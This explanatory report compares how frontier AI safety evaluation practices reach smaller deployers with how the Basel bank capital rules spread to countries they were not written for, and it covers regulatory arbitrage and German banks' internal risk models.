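# How AI safety evaluation norms set for frontier developers spread to smaller deployers

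## Frontier evaluations, deployers and the bank rules they are compared with

AI safety evaluation is the testing of an AI model, or of a product built on one, to find out what harm it could do and how often it fails. The practice developed among frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In September 2023 some of them began to publish policies naming the severe risks they would test for and the steps they would take if a model came close to posing one. Sixteen companies promised such a policy at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the evaluation group METR. By then, parts of the practice had also entered law in the European Union and California.

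Nearly every other organisation that uses AI is a deployer, meaning it uses a system or offers it to others, usually without having trained the underlying model. Expectations meant for a handful of developers can still reach these firms, but the oldest frontier policy is only three years old, too recent to show much about what happens when they do. Bank regulation has a longer record. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that writes international minimum standards, set capital rules with cross-border banks in mind, and many small banks now have to follow rules derived from them.

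### One model, three firms

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer trains a general-purpose language model. A legal-software company fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, here court decisions and legal memos. The company sells the result as a research assistant, and a law office with ten lawyers subscribes. The software company is a downstream modifier and the law office is a deployer, but usage varies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls the firm that adapts the model the "deployer" and would count the law office as a professional user.

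The developer holds the training data, the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and versions of the model with the safeguards switched off. Firms further down the chain rarely have all of that. Because of such differences, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that each firm take on the tests for which it has enough information and ability to do something useful, or substantially more than the others have. Tests for dangerous capabilities then fall to the developer. The profile is voluntary guidance, but a practical argument supports it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that some risks are easier to deal with in the model than in the products built on it. For example, one change to the model can stop it from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than overlapping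 safeguards in every product.

The software company can test the fine-tuned model and has reason to do so. Fine-tuned versions often have capabilities that the original lacks, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that a company that substantially changes a model consider also taking on some of the developer's testing. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, even when the new data are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) suspect that most well-meaning developers do not know when this has happened to their product (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*).

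Running a safety benchmark before and after fine-tuning may not show reliably whether a model has become less safe. When Fraser and colleagues made trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up, the safety results varied surprisingly. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that conclusions about fine-tuning's effect on safety could change with the choice of benchmark and evaluator. Some fine-tuned models answered the safety prompts incoherently, and automated judges could not score those answers reliably. Both papers come from one group at Canada's National Research Council, so they are weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. They are still relevant to small modifiers, who are most likely to use off-the-shelf tests like these.

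A law firm sees almost nothing of a model's internals, but it does see the work the model is used for. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) uses a law firm as its running example and lists what only the firm can observe: which requests come in, how its lawyers check the drafts, and whether a mistake stays in the office or reaches a client or a court.

Each firm therefore depends on the others for information. The office needs to know when the model or the product changes, because otherwise it may test one version and use another, and the developer needs reports of failures that its own tests missed. Firms share some of this information through documents. In a hiring example in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a model provider gives technical information to a bank that builds a recruitment tool, and the bank gives instructions for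 use to its human-resources department. Sharing anything beyond what EU law requires depends on written agreements between the parties.

Developers have sometimes withheld or limited access to information about how they built and tested their models, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products. They also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

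### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. The developer starts from a threat model, which describes a plausible route from the AI system to a catastrophe, such as a novice making a known pathogen with the model's help. From this the developer derives a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that route becomes possible. Testers then give the model tasks that stand in for steps along the route. They try to elicit its full ability, because underestimating it would make the model seem safer than it is. If the model comes near the threshold, the developer's policy calls for tighter security around the weights, safeguards on use or, failing those, a halt.

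Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common threat models in the published policies. The policies vary, though. METR found that nine of the twelve include capability thresholds and only seven commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body founded in 2023, had studied more than thirty frontier systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In a recent evaluation, published on 1 December 2026 as *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it measured how well two OpenAI models could attack a computer network on their own. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network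 took five months to design, build and secure, and that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes alongside the headline result that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the attacker a head start.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute judged that the results support OpenAI's view that both newer models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can meet that threshold by planning and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

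The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, which a ten-lawyer office could afford, but the office could not afford the five months of specialist work that preceded it. As an ordinary customer, it would also be testing the public version with the safeguards on, which is not the version used in the evaluation. A small deployer cannot reasonably be expected to do this kind of testing.

### Testing on local work

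A local evaluation is a deployer's test of how well an AI tool works on its own data, users and tasks. Reynolds describes one for his law firm. The firm writes down a claim that its own files could refute: on questions about termination clauses in Ontario, fewer than 3% of memos will contain a substantive defect after a lawyer has reviewed them. It records the product's exact version and settings, takes one request from each of 200 later client files, and scores the finished memos.

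If the firm finds one defective memo in 200, it can rule out a true defect rate of 3% or more at 95% confidence, but it cannot if it finds two. A small office might need years to collect 200 files on one kind of question, and the product will have changed by then.

The institute's test and the law firm's differ in what they measure as well as in scale. Zero Energy tested the most a model can do with its protections off, where a single success matters because one successful attacker is enough to cause harm. The law firm wants to know how often the product goes wrong on ordinary requests, as sold and as its own lawyers use it. The product may invent case citations even if its model is far too weak to break into a network.

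Reynolds's main argument is that two studies can each be sound without together forming a sound chain of evidence. A benchmark may show how a base model answers set legal questions, while the firm's study concerns memos from a tool that searches legal sources, after human review. Unless somebody tests the link between the two, the benchmark does not support the firm's conclusions about its memos. He cites vendors who advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations, or made-up content, because of how the tools worked. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The firm still has to sample its own memos, but a developer's results can help it decide what to sample if they are detailed enough to show, for example, where citation errors cluster.

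### Bank capital in one sum

A bank's capital is roughly the money its owners have put in plus the profits it has kept. The rest of its funding comes from depositors and other lenders, and losses fall on the owners first. Suppose a bank funds a $100 loan with $8 of capital and $92 of deposits. If the borrower repays only $95, the owners lose $5 and the depositors lose nothing.

How much capital is enough depends on how risky the assets are. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) dealt with this by sorting assets into five classes, with weights of 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%, and setting minimum capital at 8% of the weighted total:

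minimum capital = 8% × risk weight × amount

A bank must hold $8 of capital against a $100 corporate loan weighted at 100% (0.08 × 1.00 × $100) and $4 against a $100 mortgage weighted at 50% (0.08 × 0.50 × $100). The Committee gave home loans the lower weight because losses on them had been very low in most countries. A bank with both loans has $150 of risk-weighted assets, and holding the required $12 gives it a risk-weighted capital ratio of 12/150, or 8%.

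The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets, without weights. For this bank it is 12/200, or 6%. If the bank replaces the corporate loan with a second mortgage, its required capital falls to $8 and its leverage ratio at that minimum falls to 4%, though its total assets are unchanged. The Committee knew of the unweighted measure but preferred weights, partly because they do not discourage a bank from holding safe assets. Required capital therefore depends heavily on the weights, and the Committee admitted that some of them were broad-brush judgements.

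A threshold like this gives firms a reason to engage in regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging activities, legal form, location or measurements so that a lighter rule applies while the risk stays much the same. Under the 1988 text, if a bank promised a company that it could borrow up to $100 at any time in the next two years, half of that promise counted as a loan, and the bank needed $4 of capital. A promise for one year or less needed no capital. A bank could therefore promise the money for 364 days, renew the promise each year, and carry much the same risk without holding any capital against it or breaking any rule.

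The 1988 calculation suited small banks because anyone could do it on paper. Banks use statistical models for much of their other work, such as estimating how many borrowers will default. Later rules also let some banks set their capital requirement with an internal model, which is the bank's own model, approved by its supervisor. Relying on models creates a need for model validation, in which people independent of a model's builders check that it is sound and performs as intended. Model validation is the closest practice in bank regulation to AI evaluation, and it requires staff that a small bank may not have.

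The usual answer to that difficulty is proportionality, which means fitting a rule's demands to the size, complexity and risk of the firm. Raihan Zamil, of the Bank for International Settlements, breaks it down into who gets different treatment, which standards change for them, and how. Firms may be fully exempt from a standard, follow a modified version or follow a separate domestic rule. Proportionate rules can still be strict. Some authorities outside the Committee exempt their banks from the capital charge for trading losses but require more than 8% capital overall.

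### How a norm spreads

Law is the plainest way for a standard to spread. The Basel accord had no legal force and left each country to decide how to implement it. *General Risk-Based Capital Rules* records that the four US federal banking agencies did this in 1989 by issuing binding rules for American banks. The Basel Committee had international business in mind, but the European Community was meanwhile preparing a capital rule for credit institutions generally. A savings bank with no foreign customers could therefore come under much the same standard as a global bank.

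Supervisors can also spread a norm without a statute, by telling banks what they expect to find when they examine them. The Committee foresaw something close to this in 1988, when it said that some countries might apply the framework informally alongside their existing rules so that banks could start adjusting before the law changed. Because expectations are vaguer than rules, a small bank may be unsure how far one applies to it. It has good reason to follow the expectation anyway, since the body that wrote it also inspects the bank.

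The third route is through trading partners. A bank that wants credit from foreign banks has to look sound by a measure they recognise. The Committee chose equity and published reserves as the core of capital partly because most market judgements of a bank's strength already relied on them. Zamil makes a similar point that countries outside the Committee don't have to adopt its standards, but their authorities still have to consider whether others will recognise their rules. A small AI firm faces similar pressure when a customer will not sign a contract until it has seen test results.

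All three have operated in banking since 1988, on lenders of every size and under a numerical standard. Banks also file regular accounts with their supervisors, so economists can check how much capital small banks held before and after a rule changed, and how many stayed just under the size at which a stricter rule began. AI evaluation is too new to have produced such figures.

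## How the Basel capital rules reached countries they were not written for

Twelve countries wrote the 1988 accord: the Group of Ten (which had eleven members) and Luxembourg. By 2005, regulators in more than 120 countries were applying it (Jones and Zeitz, 2017, *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*). Few of those countries had any say in its contents, and many had banks that did little or no business abroad.

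### Equal terms for international banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wanted to make the international banking system sounder and to have banks from different countries compete on fairer terms. Capital requirements affect competition because shareholders' money usually costs a bank more than deposits do. If one country requires $4 of capital against a $100 loan and another requires $8, banks from the first country can lend more cheaply. Banks in the second country then have a reason to press their government for a lower requirement.

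According to Cynthia Lichtenstein's *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals For International Convergence*, every industrial country wanted sound multinational banks, because those banks provided the international payments system, but each also wanted its own banks to outperform foreign rivals. Governments acting separately would therefore tend to compete by loosening their rules, and a common minimum limits how far they can loosen them. When banks and supervisors commented on the first draft, the Basel Committee rejected changes that would have weakened its emphasis on high-quality capital or altered the framework's "competitive neutrality".

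Neither aim had much to do with purely local banks, so the Committee applied its minimum to "internationally active banks". It sent the text to supervisors worldwide but encouraged countries outside the group to adopt it only for banks with significant international business.

Hohl, Sison and colleagues note in *The Basel framework in 100 jurisdictions* (2018) that the Basel Committee has deliberately never defined "internationally active", so each country decides which banks the term covers. Many made no distinction and applied the rules to purely domestic banks as well. This was easy because the first accord was simple, and adopting it gave a country's rules some international recognition. Jones and Zeitz add that copying a standard takes far fewer resources than designing one. A regulator who has followed international practice is also harder to blame after a crisis.

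### What Basel II and Basel III added

The 1988 accord gave every company loan the same weight, whether the borrower was a sound multinational or a failing shop. Banks exploited such gaps between the weights and the real risks through securitisation, packaging loans into securities to sell to investors.

Basel II, which the Committee agreed in 2004, kept the 8% minimum but tied the risk weights more closely to each borrower's credit risk. A bank could base the weights on outside credit ratings or, with its supervisor's approval, calculate its requirement with internal models. Basel II also added a capital requirement for operational risk (losses from failed processes, staff errors or outside events), guidance for supervisors, and rules on what banks must disclose. Jones and Zeitz report that it lowered the capital required of the largest banks in member countries, by close to 30% in some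 cases, and that much of its agenda came from industry proposals.

Basel II also made capital requirements much harder to calculate. Jones (2020), in *Regulatory interdependence in global finance*, cites the economist Andrew Haldane's estimate that a large bank might need over 200 million calculations to determine its requirement.

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 showed that many banks had underestimated their risks and held too little capital. The Committee responded with Basel III, which it agreed in stages between 2010 and 2017. The total minimum stayed at 8% of risk-weighted assets, but banks had to meet more of it with shareholders' money, holding common equity worth at least 4.5% of those assets. They also had to hold a buffer of another 2.5% in common equity on top of the minimum. A bank that dips into the buffer faces limits on payouts to shareholders and staff.

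Basel III also introduced a minimum leverage ratio of 3%. If a bank's internal model gives its assets an average risk weight of 20%, the risk-weighted rule requires $1.60 of capital per $100 of assets (0.08 × 0.20 × $100), and the leverage ratio raises that to $3. The leverage ratio is stricter whenever the average weight is below 37.5%, because 8% of 37.5% is 3%. It therefore gives some protection when a model's weights are too low, whatever the reason.

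Two further rules deal with a bank running out of cash, which can happen even when it has enough capital. The liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to get through 30 days of stress. The net stable funding ratio requires it to fund long-term lending with money that is likely to stay, such as long-term debt and steady deposits. Basel III also added extra requirements for banks whose failure would endanger the financial system, and a buffer that regulators can raise during a credit boom. By Jones and Zeitz's count, Basel I had 30 pages, Basel II more than 300 and Basel III more than 600.

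### What a hundred other countries kept and dropped

In May 2018 the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, surveyed 100 jurisdictions outside the Basel Committee. Hohl and colleagues found that all of them had some version of the risk-weighted capital rules.

| Region | Basel I | Basel II | Basel III | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 5 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
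| Americas | 16 | 1 | 6 | 23 |
| Asia and Pacific | 7 | 3 | 8 | 18 |
| Europe | 1 | 1 | 31 | 33 |
| Middle East | 1 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| All | 30 | 10 | 60 | 100 |

Many jurisdictions are in the Basel III column because of European law. Of the 33 European jurisdictions, 23 followed EU legislation. Outside Europe, 29 of 67 had reached Basel III.

Hohl and colleagues also defined Basel III adoption loosely. They counted a country if it had adopted the new definition of capital, the new minimum ratios and at least two of Basel II's methods for measuring risk, even if it had not adopted the leverage ratio or either liquidity rule. Of all 100 jurisdictions, 54 had adopted the liquidity coverage ratio, but only 16 had adopted the leverage ratio and 15 the net stable funding ratio.

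Almost all the countries (97 of 100) had also made some part of the risk-weighted rules lighter or stricter than the Basel text. Of the 30 countries still on Basel I, 26 did not apply the capital charge for trading losses, which the Committee had added in 1996. Leaving it out may be sensible where banks trade little. But across the three groups, 42 countries required more capital in total than the version of Basel they followed, and some required as much as 15% of risk-weighted assets.

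Regulators seldom designed these changes for small banks in particular. In 55 of the 97 countries, they made the same changes for every bank. A small bank's obligations therefore depended mainly on its country, and it often faced the same rules as the largest bank there.

The net stable funding ratio is hard to meet where capital markets are thin, because banks there have few places to borrow for long periods. That probably explains much of its slow spread. Few countries took up the leverage ratio, even though it is simpler than the rules countries did adopt. One reason is that EU countries at that stage required banks only to report it.

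The omission matters most where banks use internal models. Forty of the 60 Basel III countries allowed them for at least one kind of risk. Six of the 40 had the leverage ratio, and another 24, all European, had an older floor that stopped modelled capital requirements from falling too far below Basel I levels. The remaining ten had neither safeguard.

An earlier round of the institute's survey, from 2015, supports the same conclusion. Jones and Zeitz divided Basel II into ten components and Basel III into eight, and found that non-members had adopted an average of 3.5 of the Basel II components and 1.3 of the Basel III components. They call this adoption "shallow and highly selective". Regulators that had adopted more were probably more willing to answer a voluntary survey, so the true averages may have been lower.

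Newer official counts cover the Committee's own members. The Basel Committee's *RCAP on timeliness* records that most of them had published rules for the final parts of Basel III by 30 September 2025. Investment Executive reported that the Committee's oversight body put adoption at about 70% in May of that year, and that regulators in the United States, Europe and Canada had been backing away from the standards. Some countries that helped write the rules were therefore hesitating over parts that non-members had already adopted.

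### Reputation and market access

If the standards were not written for these countries and fit them poorly, their regulators must have had other reasons to adopt them. In the first half of 2020, the World Bank and the Committee's consultative group asked supervisors about their motives. Ninety authorities, including some from member countries, gave usable answers. The World Bank and Basel Committee's *Proportionality in bank regulation and supervision* (2021) reports that over 80% of them applied some standards in an adapted form, while about 9% applied every standard in full.

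Authorities that had adopted standards in full most often said they wanted a more resilient banking system. They also gave reasons that had little to do with the risks their own banks posed. Some wanted to help their banks keep correspondent accounts or get better credit ratings, and others wanted to reassure supervisors in countries where their banks operated. Pressure from peers and neighbouring countries also influenced them.

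Correspondent accounts matter because a bank in a small country usually cannot make payments in dollars or euros by itself. It pays through an account at a large foreign bank, its correspondent. If the correspondent loses confidence and closes the account, local importers may have no way to pay their suppliers. The correspondent cannot easily judge how well a distant supervisor does its job, but it can check whether the country has adopted Basel III.

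Foreign supervisors can also make expansion expensive. Before a bank opens abroad, the host country's supervisor assesses whether the bank's home regulation is adequate, partly by checking compliance with Basel. As Jones and Zeitz explain, a bank that fails this assessment has to set up a separate local company instead of a branch. A branch is cheaper to run because the bank can raise money wherever funding costs least and lend it wherever it earns most. This kind of access to foreign markets was a major reason Taiwan and South Korea adopted Basel I in the 1990s.

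Jones gives a more political account. She led a study of eleven cases in Africa, Asia and Latin America, based on interviews with more than 200 regulators, bankers and other specialists. She concludes that concern about financial risk was rarely the main reason for adopting the standards. She opens with the example of Iran. Three days after sanctions ended in January 2016, the governor of its central bank promised to implement the latest international standards. Foreign companies wanted to do business in the country but saw its banks as a critical weakness, and the governor hoped to reassure them.

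Her conclusion seems to conflict with the 2021 survey, in which resilience ranked first. But the surveyed authorities that applied every standard in full were mostly from high-income countries in Europe and Central Asia, while Jones studied low- and lower-middle-income countries. The supervisors surveyed also had some reason to cite resilience because it was the respectable answer and the questionnaire came from the World Bank and the Committee's own consultative group. For poorer countries, interviews with several sides are better evidence than the survey.

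Jones finds that the push to adopt Basel standards in those countries often came from politicians who hoped to build a financial centre like Singapore's or Mauritius's, or from large local banks that wanted to expand abroad. Regulators also picked up the standards from colleagues in other countries. Governments that directed lending themselves and politicians who used banks to reward their allies had reason to resist rules that assume a market in credit. Small domestic banks objected to the cost. Jones expects the strongest opposition from small, weak banks because their costs are highest, but she also finds that banks rarely dominate the politics of regulation in these countries.

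The case studies suggested that foreign banks mattered less to adoption than Jones and Zeitz had expected in 2017. Foreign banks usually adapted to local conditions and took much the same position as domestic ones. Jones and Zeitz had argued that foreign banks would favour adoption because they already complied at home and could gain an advantage over local rivals that did not.

The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank also put pressure on countries to adopt the standards. Walter writes in *The political economy of post crisis regulatory response* that the spread of Basel I at first received little attention. After the Asian financial crises of the late 1990s, the G7 governments began to promote adoption through the two institutions' joint assessments of countries' financial systems. The standards remained voluntary, which limited the institutions' ability to enforce them. Still,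 some authorities in the 2021 survey said they had adopted standards in full partly to comply with the assessments' recommendations.

Official advice to poorer countries was cautious. The IMF, the World Bank and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, told countries with few international links or weak supervisory capacity to start with the Basel Core Principles, which are general principles of good supervision meant for every country. These countries could adopt the more advanced capital standards later, at a pace that suited them. In practice, Jones found, the IMF and the World Bank sometimes encouraged adopting them and sometimes advised against it. A government that depended on an IMF or World Bank programme had good reason to follow the advice either way.

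Countries in similar positions therefore made different choices. In 2015 Kenya was implementing nine components of the newer standards, while neighbouring Tanzania and Ethiopia, as well as Rwanda, still used Basel I. Only three of Jones's eleven cases had adopted any part of Basel II or III when her project began that year. By January 2019 all but Ethiopia had adopted some part, though none had adopted everything.

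### Better supervision or compliance on paper

The spread of the rules may have improved supervision, or it may have been largely for show. The case for improvement is strongest for Basel I and the Core Principles, which Jones says are widely regarded as useful for poorer countries. Hohl and colleagues also found that some countries on Basel I or II had borrowed individual parts of Basel III to strengthen their own rules.

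Adoption often made little difference to how much capital banks held, because many already held more than the minimum. More than a third of African regulators, for example, required more capital than either Basel II or Basel III did. Jones and Zeitz cite a 2011 World Bank survey in which only 15% of regulators outside the Committee said that Basel II had significantly affected bank capital. Where it did, capital usually rose.

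Any improvement would then have to come mostly from measuring risks better and supervising banks more closely, which takes skilled staff. Even Basel II's standardised method for credit risk requires a supervisor to vet rating agencies and check how banks use their ratings. In a country where few companies have ratings, the method adds work but gives the supervisor little information about the borrowers.

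The 2021 survey offers weak support for the favourable reading. Among authorities that had adapted the standards to local conditions, about 45% said this had significantly or materially helped financial stability, and none reported harm. But fewer than a quarter had assessed whether their approach was effective, and no low-income country had. The question was also about the benefits of adapting Basel standards, not whether adopting them had done any good.

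Political scientists call it "mock compliance" when a country adopts a standard on paper without enforcing it. Dafe and Engebretsen (2023) compare Angola, Nigeria, Tanzania and Vietnam to find out when governments can sustain this. One condition they give is that openly rejecting the standards would have serious consequences. In Angola the regime had long secured support by giving credit and bank licences to insiders, so strict supervision would have hurt its allies. But after a balance-of-payments crisis in 2009 and a fall in oil prices from 2014, the country needed to keep its links with foreign banks. Adopting rules without enforcing them kept both the insiders and the foreign banks reasonably satisfied.

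Adoption was real in other countries, including Pakistan. According to the Pakistan chapter of *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries*, edited by Jones, the World Bank and the IMF drove the adoption of Basel I, politicians and then regulators took up Basel II, and the banks themselves championed Basel III once they had expanded abroad. With all three groups in favour, Pakistan went further than most countries.

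It is unclear how common mock compliance is, because the surveys count rules on the books and do not measure enforcement. Selective adoption is poor evidence of mock compliance. A regulator who forbids internal models because nobody on the staff could check them is open about the limits of the system, and probably supervises banks better than one who approves models without understanding them. For Basel II and III in poorer countries, there is fairly strong evidence that reputation drove adoption, but the evidence that adoption was for show comes from a handful of countries.

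### Banks still moved towards lighter rules

A common standard was meant to reduce what banks could gain from differences between national rules. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, tested whether banks were still taking advantage of such differences. They tracked loans and other claims held by banks from 26 mostly rich countries on borrowers in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. For each pair of countries they calculated:

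bank flow = 100 × ln(claims this year ÷ claims last year)

The result is close to the percentage growth in claims. If German banks' claims on Brazil rose from $100 million to $103 million, for example, the flow would be 2.96. The average in the data was 2.89.

Banks sent more money to places with lighter rules. Other things equal, claims on the country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities grew 2.25 percentage points a year faster than claims on the country with the most. Lending abroad grew faster when capital rules were stricter in the banks' home country, and slower when they were stricter in the receiving country. Among 301 large banks, those from stricter countries were also more likely to have a branch or subsidiary in countries with lighter rules.

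Light regulation attracted little money on its own, but much more where the receiving country had an advanced economy and protected property and creditors well. In the estimates for total lending into each country, moving from the heaviest to the lightest restrictions on bank activities added 2.61 points to its annual growth, while a one-standard-deviation improvement in creditor rights added about 6. A poor country with weak courts therefore had little to gain by advertising weak bank rules, which is consistent with so many of them trying to look well regulated.

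Governments may also change their rules in response to flows of money, which would make it hard to separate cause from effect. Houston and colleagues tried to address this in several ways, including comparing changes in rules with changes in lending. They found the same pattern each time, though they do not claim to have ruled the problem out.

Many of the countries in the study already had capital rules based on Basel I. Banks responded partly to differences outside the capital formula, such as the supervisor's independence, how much banks had to disclose and how leniently they could classify overdue loans. Two countries with the same 8% minimum can differ on all of these. Where a supervisor does not enforce the rules it has adopted, the real gap between countries may be wider than the one in these data.

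It is less certain whether such arbitrage does harm. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, Karolyi and Taboada (2015) studied 916 cross-border bank takeovers announced between 1995 and 2012. Buyers tended to come from countries with stricter rules than their targets. Share prices rose around the announcements, and rose more when the buyer came from a country with stricter rules. Writing for LSE, they conclude that some forms of regulatory arbitrage may not be cause for concern. A well-supervised buyer could improve the bank it takes over. But share prices reflect what owners expect to gain, and owners can also gain when a bank takes risks whose losses would fall partly on depositors or taxpayers.

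## Basel II in Germany: large banks use their own models, small banks do not

Germany introduced Basel II in 2007 and let each bank choose between fixed risk weights and weights based on its own estimates of how likely its borrowers were to default. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) covers 1,603 German banks, of which only 45 applied to use their own estimates. Those 45 had average assets of €133 billion, a hundred times the average for the rest, and accounted for about half of the loans in the data.

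For company loans, the fixed weights differed little from those of 1988. A loan to a company with an outside credit rating could get a different weight, but only 0.1% of the firms in the German data were rated. Loans to the rest still counted at 100%, so a bank needed $8 of capital for an unsecured $100 loan.

The alternative was the internal ratings-based approach. In its foundation version, the bank estimates only the probability that each borrower will default, and the other numbers are set by regulation. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. Both versions require staff to maintain the models and years of data. Many banks ended up with more than 100 models, and small banks did not have enough loans to spread the cost over.

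### The internal-ratings formula

A bank expects some borrowers to default every year, and it covers the average loss through the interest it charges and the provisions it sets aside. Capital is for losses above that average. The formula therefore estimates how many borrowers would default in a very bad year and subtracts the ordinary defaults. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) gives the formula in one line, but it is easier to follow in pieces:

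K = LGD × (S − PD) × A

- K is the capital requirement, as a share of the amount owed.
- PD is the probability of default, the bank's estimate of the chance that the borrower will default within a year.
- LGD is the loss given default, the share of the debt that the bank loses if that happens.
- S is the probability of default in a very bad year.
- A is an adjustment for the loan's maturity, because a borrower's finances have more time to deteriorate during a longer loan.

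The bad-year probability comes from a model in which one common factor, roughly the state of the economy, affects every borrower:

S = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)]

N is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a position on a bell curve into a probability, and G does the reverse. The 0.999 represents a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. R is the correlation, which measures how closely borrowers' fortunes follow the economy. When R is high, many borrowers get into trouble together. The Committee derived it from supervisors' data on company defaults:

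R = 0.24 − 0.12 × (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) ÷ (1 − e^(−50))

R falls from 24% for the safest companies towards 12% for the riskiest, because a weak company is more likely to fail for reasons of its own. Companies with annual sales below €50 million get a further reduction of up to four percentage points. The maturity adjustment, where M is the maturity in years and ln is the natural logarithm, is:

A = (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) ÷ (1 − 1.5 × b), with b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

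Multiplying K by 12.5 turns it into a risk weight, because 8% of 12.5 is 1. Under the foundation approach, the bank influences the result mainly through its estimate of PD, which also determines R and b.

### What a lower estimate is worth

Suppose a bank makes an unsecured $100 loan to a large company, with the standard loss given default of 45% and maturity of 2.5 years. The bank could estimate the company's probability of default at 1% or 0.5%.

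| | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation (R) | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Bad-year probability (S) | 14.03% | 9.77% |
| LGD × (S − PD) | 5.86% | 4.17% |
| Maturity adjustment (A) | 1.260 | 1.334 |
| Risk weight | 92.32% | 69.61% |
| Capital on $100 | $7.39 | $5.57 |

Both risk weights match the annex to Basel II, republished as *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019). The lower estimate reduces the capital the bank needs by $1.82, or about a quarter, which would come to about $182 million on $10 billion of similar loans. The final Basel III rules use a standard loss given default of 40% for such loans, which makes these amounts a ninth smaller.

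A lower estimate saves the most capital when the borrower already looks safe. If the bank cuts its estimate from 2% to 1.5%, also half a percentage point, it saves only $0.74.

### The case for internal models

Fixed weights encourage banks to lend to riskier companies. If every $100 company loan needs $8 of capital, a bank can earn more on that capital by lending to a weak company at a high interest rate than to a strong one at a low rate. Under the formula, a $100 loan needs $2.37 of capital if the probability of default is 0.1% and $11.99 if it is 5%.

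In *Do Not Blame Basel* (2026), Arnal and Lannoo add that internal models give banks a reason to build sound systems for measuring risk. Germany's approval process also aimed to make banks build such systems. Before a bank could use a model to calculate its required capital, it had to show that it had used the model in its own business for at least three years. After approval, it had to validate the model every year and adjust it if the estimates did not match actual defaults.

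The models did contain useful information. Behn and colleagues found that models supervisors had approved were slightly better at distinguishing future defaulters from other borrowers than models still awaiting approval. But capital requirements also depend on the level of the estimates, and a model can rank every borrower correctly while estimating each one's probability of default at half its true value.

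In 2013 the Basel Committee compared how 32 large banking groups assessed the same governments, banks and companies. Arnal and Lannoo report that, starting from a capital ratio of 10%, differences in risk weights would have moved the ratios of 22 banks by no more than one percentage point, and those of outliers by as much as two. Such a comparison cannot show whose estimates were too low, because that requires checking them against whether the borrowers later repaid.

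### One borrower, two estimates

German banks had to move their loans to the new approach in stages. Each bank submitted a plan covering up to five years, and supervisors approved its models one portfolio at a time. In the meantime, a bank's estimates determined its capital for some loans but not for others. The bank had to report estimates for both, and it could not pick individual loans to move in or out of an approved portfolio.

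Behn and colleagues used this staggered introduction as a natural experiment. They used data for 2008 to 2012 from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. They looked for companies that borrowed from two of the 45 banks at once, where one bank had already moved its loan to the new approach and the other had not. Loan contracts in Germany usually treat a default on one loan as a default on all, so both banks were estimating the same risk of default.

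Risk estimates used to set banks' capital requirements were 22 to 29% lower than estimates for the same company in the same year that were not used for this purpose. Correcting a gap of that size would raise the capital requirement for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5%.

The lower estimates were also less accurate, as the averages for the 45 banks show:

| Loans | Average estimate | Actual default rate |
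|---|---|---|
| Estimate determined capital | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Estimate did not determine capital | 2.6% | 2.2% |

The recession of 2008 and 2009 does not seem to explain the shortfall. Banks base their estimates on past defaults, so a recession could make the estimates too low, but over the same years the same banks overestimated defaults where the estimate had no effect on their capital. It is also unlikely that the weakest models were introduced first, because supervisors held back models that performed poorly or had too little data.

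The study appeared in several versions. The detailed figures given here are from the 2021 working paper, which has nearly the same abstract as the *Journal of Finance* article. Its averages give a gap of 0.8 percentage points. Behn, Haselmann and Vig put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage points in both a 2014 version and a European Central Bank working paper (2016). In the abstract of the journal article, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) omit this range and emphasise that banks understated risk more when they gained more from doing so.

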